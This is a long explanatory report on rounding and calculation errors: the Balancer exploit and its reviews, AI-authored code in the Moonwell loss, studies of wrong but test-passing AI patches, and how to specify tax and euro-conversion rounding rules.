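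From July 2021 the developers replaced that function in several new types of pool so that the scaling factor also included an exchange rate. On 20 September they added the type now called Composable Stable Pools, which later suffered most of the attacks. The factor could now be a number such as 1.058132, so the rounding instruction that had been harmless in the original pools began to discard fractions. Someone reviewing only the new function would have seen a reasonable exchange-rate calculation, because the faulty rounding was in older code that the new pools inherited.

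### Four years of Balancer reviews

Specialists reviewed Balancer v2 repeatedly. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes that firm's role in the reviews, and accounts by OpenZeppelin and Certora cover the rest of the review history.

| Reviewer and date | What the reviewers examined | Why the fault remained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | The original pools | The scaling factors did not yet include exchange rates |
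| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | An early version of Balancer v2 | The fault was not yet present |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to the original stable pools | The new pool types were outside the review |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear Pools, one of the new types | The reviewers reported the rounding but could not determine its severity |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Composable Stable Pools | The review excluded the Stable Math library |
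| Certora, 2022 | Stable pools | The proofs covered other properties |

The October 2021 review came closest to preventing the loss. Trail of Bits had already found similar rounding problems in April with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs. In October its reviewers reported a problem in how Linear Pools used the Stable Math library, which contains the pools' formulas. They could not tell whether anyone could profit from it in those pools as configured, so they gave it "undetermined severity". They also recommended extensive fuzzing to check the rounding direction of every arithmetic operation. The firm now says the attackers used the same vulnerability against Composable Stable Pools.

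A severity rating for one type of pool was little guide to the risk in others that used the same arithmetic. By October 2021, the developers had already added the pools that attackers would later target. Trail of Bits reviewed those pools a year later, but the library, which was already under suspicion, was explicitly out of scope.

Trail of Bits also points out that few people in the industry saw rounding as a serious security risk in 2021, when the largest thefts came from stolen keys and faulty access controls. That changed in 2023, when attackers used a rounding fault to empty the lending protocol Hundred Finance. In 2024, the same vulnerability led to one of the year's largest thefts, at Sonne Finance. Those attacks gave Balancer and its reviewers good reason to return to a rounding problem that nobody had been able to rate. Trail of Bits has since tightened its criteria. It rated the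 arithmetic of the Linear Pools "Moderate" in 2021 and now rates code without a comprehensive rounding strategy "Weak".

Certora's 2022 review used mathematical proof as well as manual inspection. A user who adds tokens to a Balancer pool receives shares in it. Certora proved that users' balances could never add up to more than the total number of shares, and that the pool could not issue new shares unless its assets increased. Neither property concerned the price of a swap, so a pool could satisfy both while undercharging for every trade. Certora had also replaced the formulas with simpler ones to make the proofs manageable. It now says this kind of simplification can hide small rounding differences that build up.

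Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the fault. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a user with more than they started with, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. Developers can test the first property without knowing the correct price of either swap.

These accounts come from firms explaining why their own reviews did not prevent a major loss, and each has an interest in stressing the limits of what its client hired it to examine. But the firms agree that a rounding error caused the loss. Balancer's preliminary report, published two days after the attack, gave the same cause, according to AMBCrypto.

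Estimates of the loss differ, partly because some include losses from forks, separate projects that copied Balancer's code, including the fault.

| Source | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | More than $100 million |
| Brener and colleagues | More than $120 million, including forks |

BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) puts the total at over $125 million, which also includes forks. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* gives about $130 million, made up of $113 million for Balancer, $12.4 million for the fork Bex and $3.8 million for Beets.

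AMBCrypto reported that about $33 million of the stolen money was recovered in the first days, including $12.8 million that the operators of the Berachain blockchain retrieved by changing its software. Most of the rest came from StakeWise, which had issued some of the stolen tokens. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes how a seven-member emergency group recovered $20.7 million by destroying the tokens in the attacker's wallet and issuing replacements to an address under the community's control. An ordinary business can sometimes reverse a wrong payment in a similar way, but only if it finds the error and can still reach the money. Balancer's deposits fell by 58%, from $443 million to $186 million, because of both the theft and customer withdrawals.

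### Billing errors that nobody attacked

People search smart contracts for errors to exploit, so a serious mistake may be found within minutes. In ordinary billing software, wrong figures can remain for years because nobody profits from finding them. I Like Kill Nerds' *None of My Billing Bugs Crashed Anything*, a developer's account from August 2026, describes several such errors in an app that tracks bills and forecasts for a property company.

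One payment field turned 125.40 into $12,540. To stop people entering letters, the code removed every character that was not a digit, including the decimal point. Whole amounts still worked, even with a thousands separator (1,234 became 1234), so a test suite that used only whole dollars would have passed.

The app also miscalculated the amount owed on a building job. It subtracted all payments for the job from the total of all its invoices, although each payment belonged to a particular stage of the work. Suppose one stage has an unpaid invoice for 10,000, and the company has paid 4,000 for a second stage before receiving that stage's invoice. The app would show 6,000 owing, although the company still owes 10,000 for the first stage. Marking a job as sold caused a larger error, because it removed all the job's unpaid invoices from the company's total debt.

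The error that took longest to find involved interest and land tax on unsold property. One part of the app charged these costs for the number of months the user had entered, while another charged them until the month of sale. The two totals matched if the property sold on schedule, but if it sold late, the second could be up to twice the first. The developer admits that any example written by hand would have put the sale on the planned date, and so would have passed. The app now has a test that varies the sale date and the number of months independently.

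None of these errors crashed the program or produced a log message. The developer found them by tracing each figure back to its source. This is one person's account of one app, so it cannot show how common such errors are, but they can occur without unusual technology or a hostile user.

### The dispute over AI authorship

The argument about Moonwell began on 17 February 2026, when the smart contract auditor Pashov wrote, in a post reproduced by ForkLog, that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code". Pashov based the claim on the co-author labels in the project's commits and asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded" smart contracts, meaning contracts written by an AI model with little human inspection.

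A co-author label shows that a model contributed to a commit, but not which lines it wrote. According to Rekt, Claude corrected the validation of signed numbers, added a way to avoid deploying the same price feed twice, removed an unused import and added the test that a price is positive. The list does not include the choice of the cbETH feed, yet the article later attributes the error to the AI. The article's author is anonymous, and the list may be incomplete. If it is complete, Claude worked on the code around the fault and missed it, as did Copilot and the human reviewers.

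Pashov later softened the criticism. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports the auditor's view that even a senior developer could have made the mistake, and that the project should have tested more rigorously. The OECD lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents. The machine-generated explanation in its entry, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, also acknowledges that a human could have introduced the flaw, but classifies the case as an AI incident on the grounds that the AI system's involvement in the development contributed to the flaw and caused real financial harm.

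After the loss, Ohtamaa gave Claude the pull request and asked which price-feed address was wrong and why. This is a poor test of whether the model would have caught the fault beforehand, because the question already revealed that a price-feed address was wrong. A reviewer without that clue has to decide what to check without knowing that anything is wrong.

AI may also have contributed indirectly by allowing one person to produce so much code. Protos notes that the contributor's public profile showed more than 1,000 commits in a week, or over 140 a day. Nobody can examine that many changes closely. But commits vary greatly in size, and the total does not measure how much time anyone spent on pull request 578.

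People wrote Balancer's faulty code in 2021, before AI coding agents existed, so such errors do not require an AI author. Experienced auditors either could not judge its importance or did not have it in scope. An AI reviewer might not have done better. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) tested 26 AI agents on code with known vulnerabilities, and every agent missed a fault in the Abracadabra protocol, where the program rounded in the wrong direction. The agents included one running Claude Opus 4.6, the model named in Moonwell's commits. Newer models may find such faults more often.

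The losses at Moonwell and Balancer do not show that people and AI agents make these mistakes equally often, because two cases give no error rate for either. Both cases became well known because money was lost, and price feeds that work do not get incident reports. A fair comparison would need a count of correct and faulty patches from both people and agents, on similar tasks and with the same standard of review.

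## How often patches that pass their tests are wrong

The losses at Moonwell and Balancer show how much a missed calculation error can cost, but not how often patches that pass their tests contain one. To estimate a rate, researchers recheck passing patches more strictly and count the failures. The result depends on which patches they choose and how they check them, so averaging results across studies would not give a general error rate.

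Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three AI repair systems, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's complete test suite, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug, so a patch can break another part of the program and still pass. One of the failing patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, apparently in a way that the existing decoding function could not read.

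The researchers then looked for errors that the developers' tests might miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, shows a language model both the generated patch and the reference fix, and asks it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests with unstable results. PatchDiff found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference fix, and 215 of these had passed the complete test suite.

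A patch can differ from the reference fix and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the wrong patches had passed every developer test.

One wrong patch was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, trying to create an ordinary point caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

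An undecided case involved saving and reloading a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib. The generated patch left the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the reference fix kept the canvas available. The bug report did not specify which behaviour the developers wanted. The shop's undecided rule for credit notes raises the same difficulty.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. They assume that the 77 are typical of the 260 and count none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes errors that both PatchDiff and the developers' tests missed.

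*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* reports a much higher figure, but it includes patches that did not compile or that failed tests. The study used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to repair 832 bugs in Java programs, and classified 72.7% of a sample of 812 repairs as "repair hallucinations". Only 16.38% of these, or about 12% of the sample, were wrong patches that passed all the developers' tests.

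The study's figures also imply that about 30% of the passing repairs in the sample were wrong. By its definitions, every repair without a hallucination passed the tests, which gives about 222 correct repairs and roughly 97 plausible but wrong ones. The models had no tools and gave a single answer to each request, so the rate may not apply to agents that can search a codebase and revise their work. The sample could also include several repairs of the same bug.

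### Strengthening the tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, started with 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They used a language model to write more tests in two stages. In the first, the model wrote tests for code related to the fix, including lines that its earlier tests had not run. In the second, it wrote faulty versions of the reference fix that still passed the original tests, then wrote new tests to catch those that also passed the first-stage tests. On the shop's invoice, the patch that truncates the total could be one of these faulty versions, because it passes the 1.04 test but would fail a test with a single item at 1.05.

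The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

An earlier set of additional tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Since the patches were identical, the difference between 1% and 20% comes entirely from the tests. A low rate may mean only that the tests were not thorough. Wu and colleagues add that UTBoost's developers also found faults in the software that reads the benchmark's test logs. Correcting those faults changed the recorded results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified before any new tests ran.

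The 11,041 patches are not independent, because 30 agents worked on the same 500 tasks. One additional test can therefore reject many patches. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they passed a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original test used only a text password.

Yu and colleagues also inspected 100 of the rejected patches and found 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, 7 type mismatches, 6 boundary errors, 1 off-by-one error and 4 other errors. Every category is a kind of error, so the breakdown does not show how often the new tests rejected a correct patch.

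### How stronger tests reject correct patches

Running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass, and some of the newly rejected patches may be correct. This happens when a test checks a detail that the requirement leaves open. Suppose the shop's developers fix the tax calculation in a new function called `round_total`, and their test imports that function by name. An agent's patch that does the rounding elsewhere would fail, even if it calculates the correct tax on every invoice.

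The reference fix can also be wrong. If the developers accidentally round the total half-even, tests that take their expected values from that fix will require a tax of 0.10 on a single item priced at 1.05. Those tests will reject a patch that correctly returns 0.11 and accept one that repeats the developers' mistake.

Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that were too closely tied to the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Without those 53 tasks, the count falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of the patches. They also describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is the share of tasks with unfair tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

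In an older experiment that Wu and colleagues review, researchers generated tests for 257 Java patches that earlier studies had labelled correct. The tests flagged 16 of them. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and six were false alarms.

Filtering patches with generated tests can be even more wasteful. In another experiment, such a filter discarded four out of every five patches that met the benchmark's standard. Of the patches it kept, 47.8% met the standard.

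Unfair tests were one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description.

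The auditors chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so 59.4% is probably too high for the benchmark as a whole. Even so, the faulty tasks they found make up about 16% of all 500.

OpenAI's other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact reference fix for one task when given a short extract from it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced details of tasks and fixes. A model that has memorized a fix can pass tests for requirements missing from the task description, so its score partly reflects memorization.

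OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. But SWE-bench Pro also has weak tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Patches that pass the model's own tests

Outside a benchmark, agents often have to rely on tests they wrote themselves. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such tests indicate whether a patch is correct. The study used TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both using the same language model. The researchers then checked the patches with the developers' tests, which they had withheld from both tools.

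If the patch failed the model-written test, the model could revise either of them, for up to 15 rounds.

| Model | Stage | Passed the model-written test | Of these, failed withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

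Revision gave each model 22 more passing patches, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the developers' withheld tests. Claude's other eight passed, but one was for a task whose patch had already passed the withheld tests before revision. Revision also broke the patches for two other tasks, so Claude's net gain was five tasks out of 449.

In one example, Django's administration pages displayed stored JSON data with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The model's test checked only the bug report's example, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised patch displayed that example correctly, but it showed the placeholder for empty values when data could not be written as valid JSON. The developers' test expected the page to show the data.

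Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test and telling Claude only that its patch had failed. Fewer patches passed after revision, and 8 of the 14 that passed still failed the withheld tests. Better tests helped more. When Claude could see the developers' tests for the bug, 223 patches passed them, and only 13 of those broke existing behaviour.

Both models are old, and newer ones may write better patches and tests. The study's withheld tests come from SWE-bench Verified, and some may unfairly reject correct patches. The study does not separate these cases from patches that are wrong.

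### Requirements that reviewers raise

A patch can fix the reported bug and still break one of the project's rules. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected such rules from real code reviews and built 303 repair tasks around them in 75 Python projects. Each task has one test for the bug and another for the rule. In one task, a program must reject an unsupported type of data, and the rule is that its error message must name the type.

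Four models attempted the tasks, and their instructions included the rule. Of the 644 patches that passed the test for the bug, 221 (34%) broke the rule. GPT-5.5, which fixed the most bugs, broke the rule in 67 of its 227 passing patches (30%).

The models followed the rule more often when the researchers stated it, but not always. Among GPT-5.5's patches that fixed the bug, 70.5% also followed the rule when it was stated and 54.6% when it was not. Stating the rule may also have made the bugs harder to fix. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 71.6% of tasks without the rule and 61.7% with it. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

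He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural fix for the bug could break the rule. The 34% is therefore the rate at which agents break a rule when they have a realistic opportunity, and it is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary maintenance.

Maintainers apply an even broader standard when deciding whether to merge a patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they would have accepted 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for that rate, METR found that they would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

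The maintainers rejected some of the patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so this does not mean that half of the patches gave wrong results. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the coding company Cognition, sets a similar standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues presented the first version in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) and asked whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the next version combined withheld tests with criteria written by maintainers, which covered correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and project conventions.

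These criteria cover style as well as behaviour, so an overall score would not show how many patches passed their tests but behaved wrongly. Someone responsible for an invoicing program would need that figure.

### What the rates mean for financial software

Little of the code in these studies handles money. According to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), 850 of the full SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from Django, 386 from SymPy and 229 from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, almost two thirds in total. None of the benchmark's 12 projects is an accounting or billing program. The projects in SWE-Gate include web frameworks, command-line tools and data-analysis libraries, but He and colleagues do not list finance among the projects' fields.

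None of these studies reports a separate error rate for rounding, currency conversion or pricing. The nearest figures come from Yu and colleagues, who found six boundary errors and one off-by-one error among the 100 rejected patches they inspected. These counts don't give an error rate for all passing patches, and a wrong financial formula might be counted under "logic errors".

The general rates could be too high for financial software. Once a company has written down its tax rule, every invoice has one correct amount that developers can test for exactly, so there would be fewer undecidable cases like the Matplotlib figure. A company that checks its calculations thoroughly would also reject more wrong patches before they counted as passing. And most of the measured rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025, which current models outperform.

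Many patches to financial software also change something other than a calculation, such as a login page or the layout of a report. If one passing patch in ten changes a calculation and a fifth of those are wrong, calculation errors affect only 2% of all passing patches. Someone who reviews only the tax code would see a much higher error rate.

There are also reasons to expect a higher rate for patches that do change a calculation. An agent may have no way to find the rule, or may know the rule but apply it too narrowly. In SWE-Gate, some rules required a fix to cover more than the reported case, much as a tax rule for invoices might also have to cover refunds. Of GPT-5.5's patches that fixed the bug in those tasks, only 63% followed the rule.

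Rounding errors are also harder to detect than many other faults, so a study could undercount them. When ties are rare, a second check on a few random amounts would probably miss a wrong rounding mode, and the study would count the patch as correct.

Memorization could widen the gap further, because a model's training data may include Django's public fixes but is much less likely to include fixes to a company's private billing system.

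An error rate also doesn't measure how much each error costs. A patch that overcharges one customer by a cent and a patch that prices a $2,200 token at $1.12 each count as one wrong patch.

A company could measure the rate in its own code by taking past patches that changed a calculation and passed their tests, then checking each one against the written rule, using inputs that include ties, thresholds and refunds. If it checked 100 randomly chosen patches and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to check about 300 patches without finding an error. Either result would hold only if the check could catch every kind of mistake.

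## Writing down the calculation rule before the patch is made

Before anyone changes the code, the person responsible for the calculation has to find the rule, settle its open points and write it down. The company needs the written rule to check the patch, and an agent can follow the rule only if it appears in the task or in files the agent reads.

### Finding the rule

The search for the calculation rule begins with the tax and consumer law, customer contracts, and payment network terms that bind the company. The company's own accounting policy comes next. The old program is the weakest source because its output shows only what the company has been charging, which may have been wrong.

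The law may not specify when to round. In a value added tax (VAT) dispute between the pub chain J D Wetherspoon and the UK tax authority, the British tribunal noted that neither EU directives nor UK legislation did so. VATupdate, a tax news site, lists the possibilities: each item, each line, the whole transaction, the periodic VAT return, or some other level such as a shop's daily takings. The Advocate General, who advises the European Court of Justice, concluded that member states decide this for themselves as long as they respect the principles of the common VAT system.

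The UK tax authority's guide allowed some traders to round VAT down. According to a note quoted in the Advocate General's opinion (on BAILII), this concession was meant for traders who issue VAT invoices, and it applied only if the VAT they charged customers was the same as the VAT they paid to the authority. A developer who found the sentence about rounding down and applied it to a shop's tills would be misapplying the rule.

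When sources for the calculation rule conflict, a mandatory law overrides a contract, and a contract overrides internal policy. If only the old program disagrees with the rule, the program has a bug, and correcting it may mean refunding customers. If no other source covers the point, the old program's behaviour is a reasonable default, but someone with authority over the accounts should confirm it.

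Existing behaviour can also be inconsistent. In another case on VATupdate, a retailer calculated VAT per till receipt in all its branches, but in two of them it also calculated VAT per item. An agent told to preserve the existing behaviour could copy either method, depending on which records it examined.

### What a usable rule contains

"Round once per invoice, half-up" is enough to identify the correct patch among the four for the shop's invoice. It does not cover discounts, refunds or a change of tax rate, so the next patch could still go wrong. A fuller version might look like this:

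| Item | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Tax on one invoice, in whole cents, calculated from prices that exclude tax |
| Order of operations | Add the lines, subtract any discount, multiply by 10%, round |
| Intermediate values | Exact decimals, except that a percentage discount rounds half-up to the cent |
| Rounding point | Once, on the invoice's total tax |
| Rounding mode | Half-up, with ties away from zero |
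| Leftover cents | If the invoice shows tax by line, drop each line's fraction of a cent, then add the missing cents one at a time, largest dropped fraction first and in line order if equal |
| Refunds | Tax on the items before the return, minus tax on the items the customer keeps |
| Boundaries | An invoice with no lines has tax of 0.00, and a negative price is an error |
| Effective dates | The rate on the delivery date, and for refunds the original invoice's rate |

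Another shop could make different choices. Each entry should also include its source, such as a section of the tax code or the accountant who made the decision, so that someone can check it later.

The rule's entry for intermediate values can change the tax by a cent. Suppose the shop gives 10% off an item priced at 0.94 and charges 10% tax. The discount is 0.094, which the invoice prints as 0.09. A program that subtracts the printed discount gets a price of 0.85 and a tax of 0.085, which rounds to 0.09. A program that keeps the exact discounted price of 0.846 gets a tax of 0.0846, which rounds to 0.08. Both programs round the tax once, half-up, so either result would satisfy a rule without that entry.

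The refund entry defines how to calculate the credit notes that the shop had left undecided. Suppose the customer returns the three 1.05 items one at a time. After the first return, the tax on the remaining two is 0.21, so the shop refunds 0.11 of the original 0.32. The next two refunds are 0.10 and 0.11, so the customer gets back exactly the tax paid.

Leftover cents appear when a rounded total has to be split into whole-cent parts. If the shop splits the 0.32 across the three lines, each line's exact amount is 0.105. Dropping the fractions of a cent gives 0.30 in total, which is two cents short. The three fractions are equal, so the first two lines get one extra cent each, and the invoice shows 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10.

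Sometimes amounts are rounded to a unit larger than the currency's minor unit. In Belgium, cash totals round to the nearest five cents, and FPS Economy, the economy ministry, specifies that shops first deduct any meal or gift vouchers. On a bill of 10.03 with 3.01 paid in vouchers, the customer owes 7.02 and pays 7.00. A program that rounded the bill first would calculate 7.04, which isn't a multiple of five cents.

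Boundary cases need explicit wording even when the rule seems simple. *Amount of the security*, a UK legal provision on deposits, requires rounding "to the first lower amount in pounds sterling". Under this rule, £150.40 clearly becomes £150. An amount of exactly £150.00 presumably stays the same, but a programmer who took "first lower amount" literally would reduce it to £149.

### Euro conversion

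*Council Regulation (EC) No 1103/97* (Council of the European Union, 1997) covers many of these items for currencies that the euro replaces. The rules were written for the first members of the euro area but still matter. Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026 at a rate of 1.95583 leva per euro (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

Article 4 of the regulation requires conversion rates with six significant figures and forbids programs to round or truncate them. *The Legal Framework for the Enlargement of the Euro Area* (Schäfer, 2006) explains that a program divides by the rate to get euros and multiplies by the same rate to get the national currency. Article 4 also forbids inverse rates, such as the number of euros in one lev. Schäfer explains that rounding an inverse rate causes inaccuracies over repeated conversions, particularly with large amounts. Under Article 5, the program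 then rounds the final amount to the nearest cent, with exact ties rounded up.

Suppose an agent is fixing a Bulgarian billing program that does all its other currency conversions by multiplication. For consistency, the agent converts leva to euros by multiplying by 0.51129, the inverse rate rounded to five decimals.

| Leva | Euros by division (correct) | Euros by multiplying by 0.51129 |
|---|---|---|
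| 3.10 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| 100.00 | 51.13 | 51.13 |
| 653.96 | 334.36 | 334.36 |
| 655.12 | 334.96 | 334.96 |
| 100,000.00 | 51,129.19 | 51,129.00 |

A test at 100 leva passes with either method. Tests copied from the worked examples in the law firm CMS's *Dual Pricing obligations*, which use 653.96 and 655.12, would also pass. CMS chose these amounts to show rounding down and rounding up, which both methods do the same way.

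The inverse rate is too low by about 0.0000019 euros per lev. Above about 5,316 leva, the error is more than a cent, so every converted amount is wrong. Below that, an amount is wrong only if the error pushes it across a rounding boundary. The smallest such amount is 3.10 leva, where division gives 1.585005 and multiplication gives 1.584999. Adding another digit to the inverse rate doesn't solve the problem, because 0.511292 converts 100,000 leva to 51,129.20, a cent too much.

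A conversion between two national currencies must go through euros. Article 4 allows a program to round the intermediate euro amount, but to no fewer than three decimals. The regulation permits a different method only if it produces the same results. Suppose an old balance of 1,000 Belgian francs is converted to leva. At 40.3399 francs per euro, the balance is 24.78935 euros. Rounding that to 24.789 and multiplying by 1.95583 leva per euro gives 48.48 leva, but rounding it to 24.79 first gives 48.49.

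Article 5 applies to "monetary amounts to be paid or accounted for", and companies disagreed about what that included. In 2001 the mobile operator O2 converted its German per-minute prices to euros and rounded them to the cent. A consumer association sued, arguing that this raised prices. According to the European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Court States Which Rounding Rules Apply to Monetary Amounts and Tariffs* (2004), a per-minute price is only an input to the bill, so O2 did not have to round it. O2 could round it only if this had no real effect on what customers paid, which the German court had to determine.

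Rounding a converted tariff before calculating the bill can noticeably change the total. A tariff of 0.29 leva a minute is about 0.1483 euros. For 1,000 minutes, a program that rounds only the bill charges 148.27 euros, while one that first rounds the tariff to 0.15 charges 150.00 euros. Both programs round correctly at every step.

Bulgaria also has a separate rounding rule for wages, benefits and pensions. They round up whenever the third decimal is above zero, while prices round half-up, according to evroto.bg, the official changeover website. A price of 1,000 leva becomes 511.29 euros, but a wage of 1,000 leva becomes 511.30. At 100 leva both come to 51.13, so a test at that amount would also fail to catch a payroll program that used the price rule.

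The regulation does not define "up" for a negative amount, so a tie could be rounded towards zero or away from it. The European Commission's *The Introduction Of The Euro And The Rounding Of Currency Amounts* (1998) is a 37-page paper that answers questions people had sent in about the rounding rules.

### Japanese invoices and US loan rates

Japan's invoice system for consumption tax, in force since October 2023, specifies when to round the tax but lets the seller choose the rounding mode. The seller rounds the tax once for each tax rate on each invoice. If an invoice includes goods at two rates, the program totals the goods at each rate separately and rounds the tax on each total.

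Amounts are in whole yen, so suppose the shop's items are 105 yen each. The exact 10% tax on three items is 31.5 yen, which a business may lawfully round down to 31 or half-up to 32. The rule does not allow it to round the tax on each line half-up and add the results, which would give 33. An agent working on a Japanese invoicing program therefore needs to check the law for when to round and the company's policy for how to round.

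Under US Regulation Z, which governs how lenders disclose the cost of consumer credit, a disclosed annual percentage rate generally counts as accurate if it is within one eighth of a percentage point of the exact rate. The limit is one quarter of a point for certain irregular loans, such as those with several advances. If the exact rate on an ordinary loan is 7%, a lender may disclose anything from 6.875% to 7.125%.

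A developer should not copy that tolerance into the tests. It covers the disclosed rate, not the interest the lender collects, where an error of one eighth of a point on a balance of 100,000 comes to 125 a year. Even for the disclosed rate, a patch that shifted every result by 0.1 points would be legal on its own but leave almost no room for other errors. The written rule should separately list the legal tolerance and the precision the company expects from its program.

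### Text, tables and contracts in code

The simplest way to give an agent the rule is to put it in the task as ordinary text. Anyone can write and check it, but programmers may read the same sentence differently. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports on interviews with lawyers and programmers in a French government agency. The lawyers wrote a prose specification, and the programmers worked from it, often without looking at the law. The specification was often ambiguous or incomplete, so the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but budget cuts limited their number and quality.

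A table of worked examples removes some of the ambiguity. For the shop's invoice, "three items at 1.05, tax 0.32" rules out all three wrong patches, but "one item at 1.04, tax 0.10" fits all four patches. A table also covers only the amounts it lists, so it works better alongside the text, which covers the others. A disagreement between the two reveals a mistake.

Developers can also attach the rule to the code as a contract, a formal statement of what a function requires and guarantees. For the invoice, the contract would require prices of zero or more and guarantee that the result equals the exact tax on their total, rounded once, half-up. A tool can then check the code against the contract.

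Chandramohan and colleagues at Oracle Labs tried this with contracts in JML, the Java Modeling Language. They had no human-written contracts, so they used a language model to generate them from the faulty function, its tests and the functions it called. A verification tool then checked the faulty code against each contract. An error could mean either that the contract was wrong or that it was right and had exposed the bug, so they used the model to classify each error.

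The repair system first tried to fix each of 257 Java bugs without a contract. If that failed, it tried again with a contract added to the model's instructions. It found patches that passed the tests for 75 bugs, compared with 63 for the original system without contracts. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt rather than from the contract.

| Type of bug | Number of bugs | Passing patches without contracts | Passing patches with contracts |
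|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 145 | 30 | 34 |
| Wrong handling of edge cases | 33 | 10 | 12 |
| Text manipulation | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Missing object (null pointer) | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Index out of range | 15 | 6 | 6 |

Contracts made no difference for null-pointer and out-of-range index errors, where the error makes the required behaviour fairly clear, but they helped with errors in logic, edge cases and text. Rounding errors are more like the second group, because an incorrect tax of 0.33 doesn't show what the program should have charged.

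Some of the generated contracts were wrong, and the tests did not detect the errors. In one bug, a program that encodes words by their sound changed "mb" to "m2" at the start of a word instead of the end. Both the patch and its contract were incorrect. The patch would still mishandle the input "mb123", but no test used such an input. Chandramohan and colleagues concluded that a person has to be available to correct the patch or the contract. They also found that JML could not express some of the conditions they needed.

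### Catala, a language for legal rules

Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language that keeps each paragraph of a law beside the code that implements it. Laws often give a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes after many paragraphs. In Catala, a programmer can write them in the same order, and the program applies an exception whenever its conditions hold. A lawyer can then compare each paragraph with its code.

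Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to write out the rules for French family benefits, which are spread over 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders. They compared the program's results with those of the government's online calculator and found no differences. The calculator had no option for a child in the care of social services, so they read the source code behind it, which is part of the OpenFisca project.

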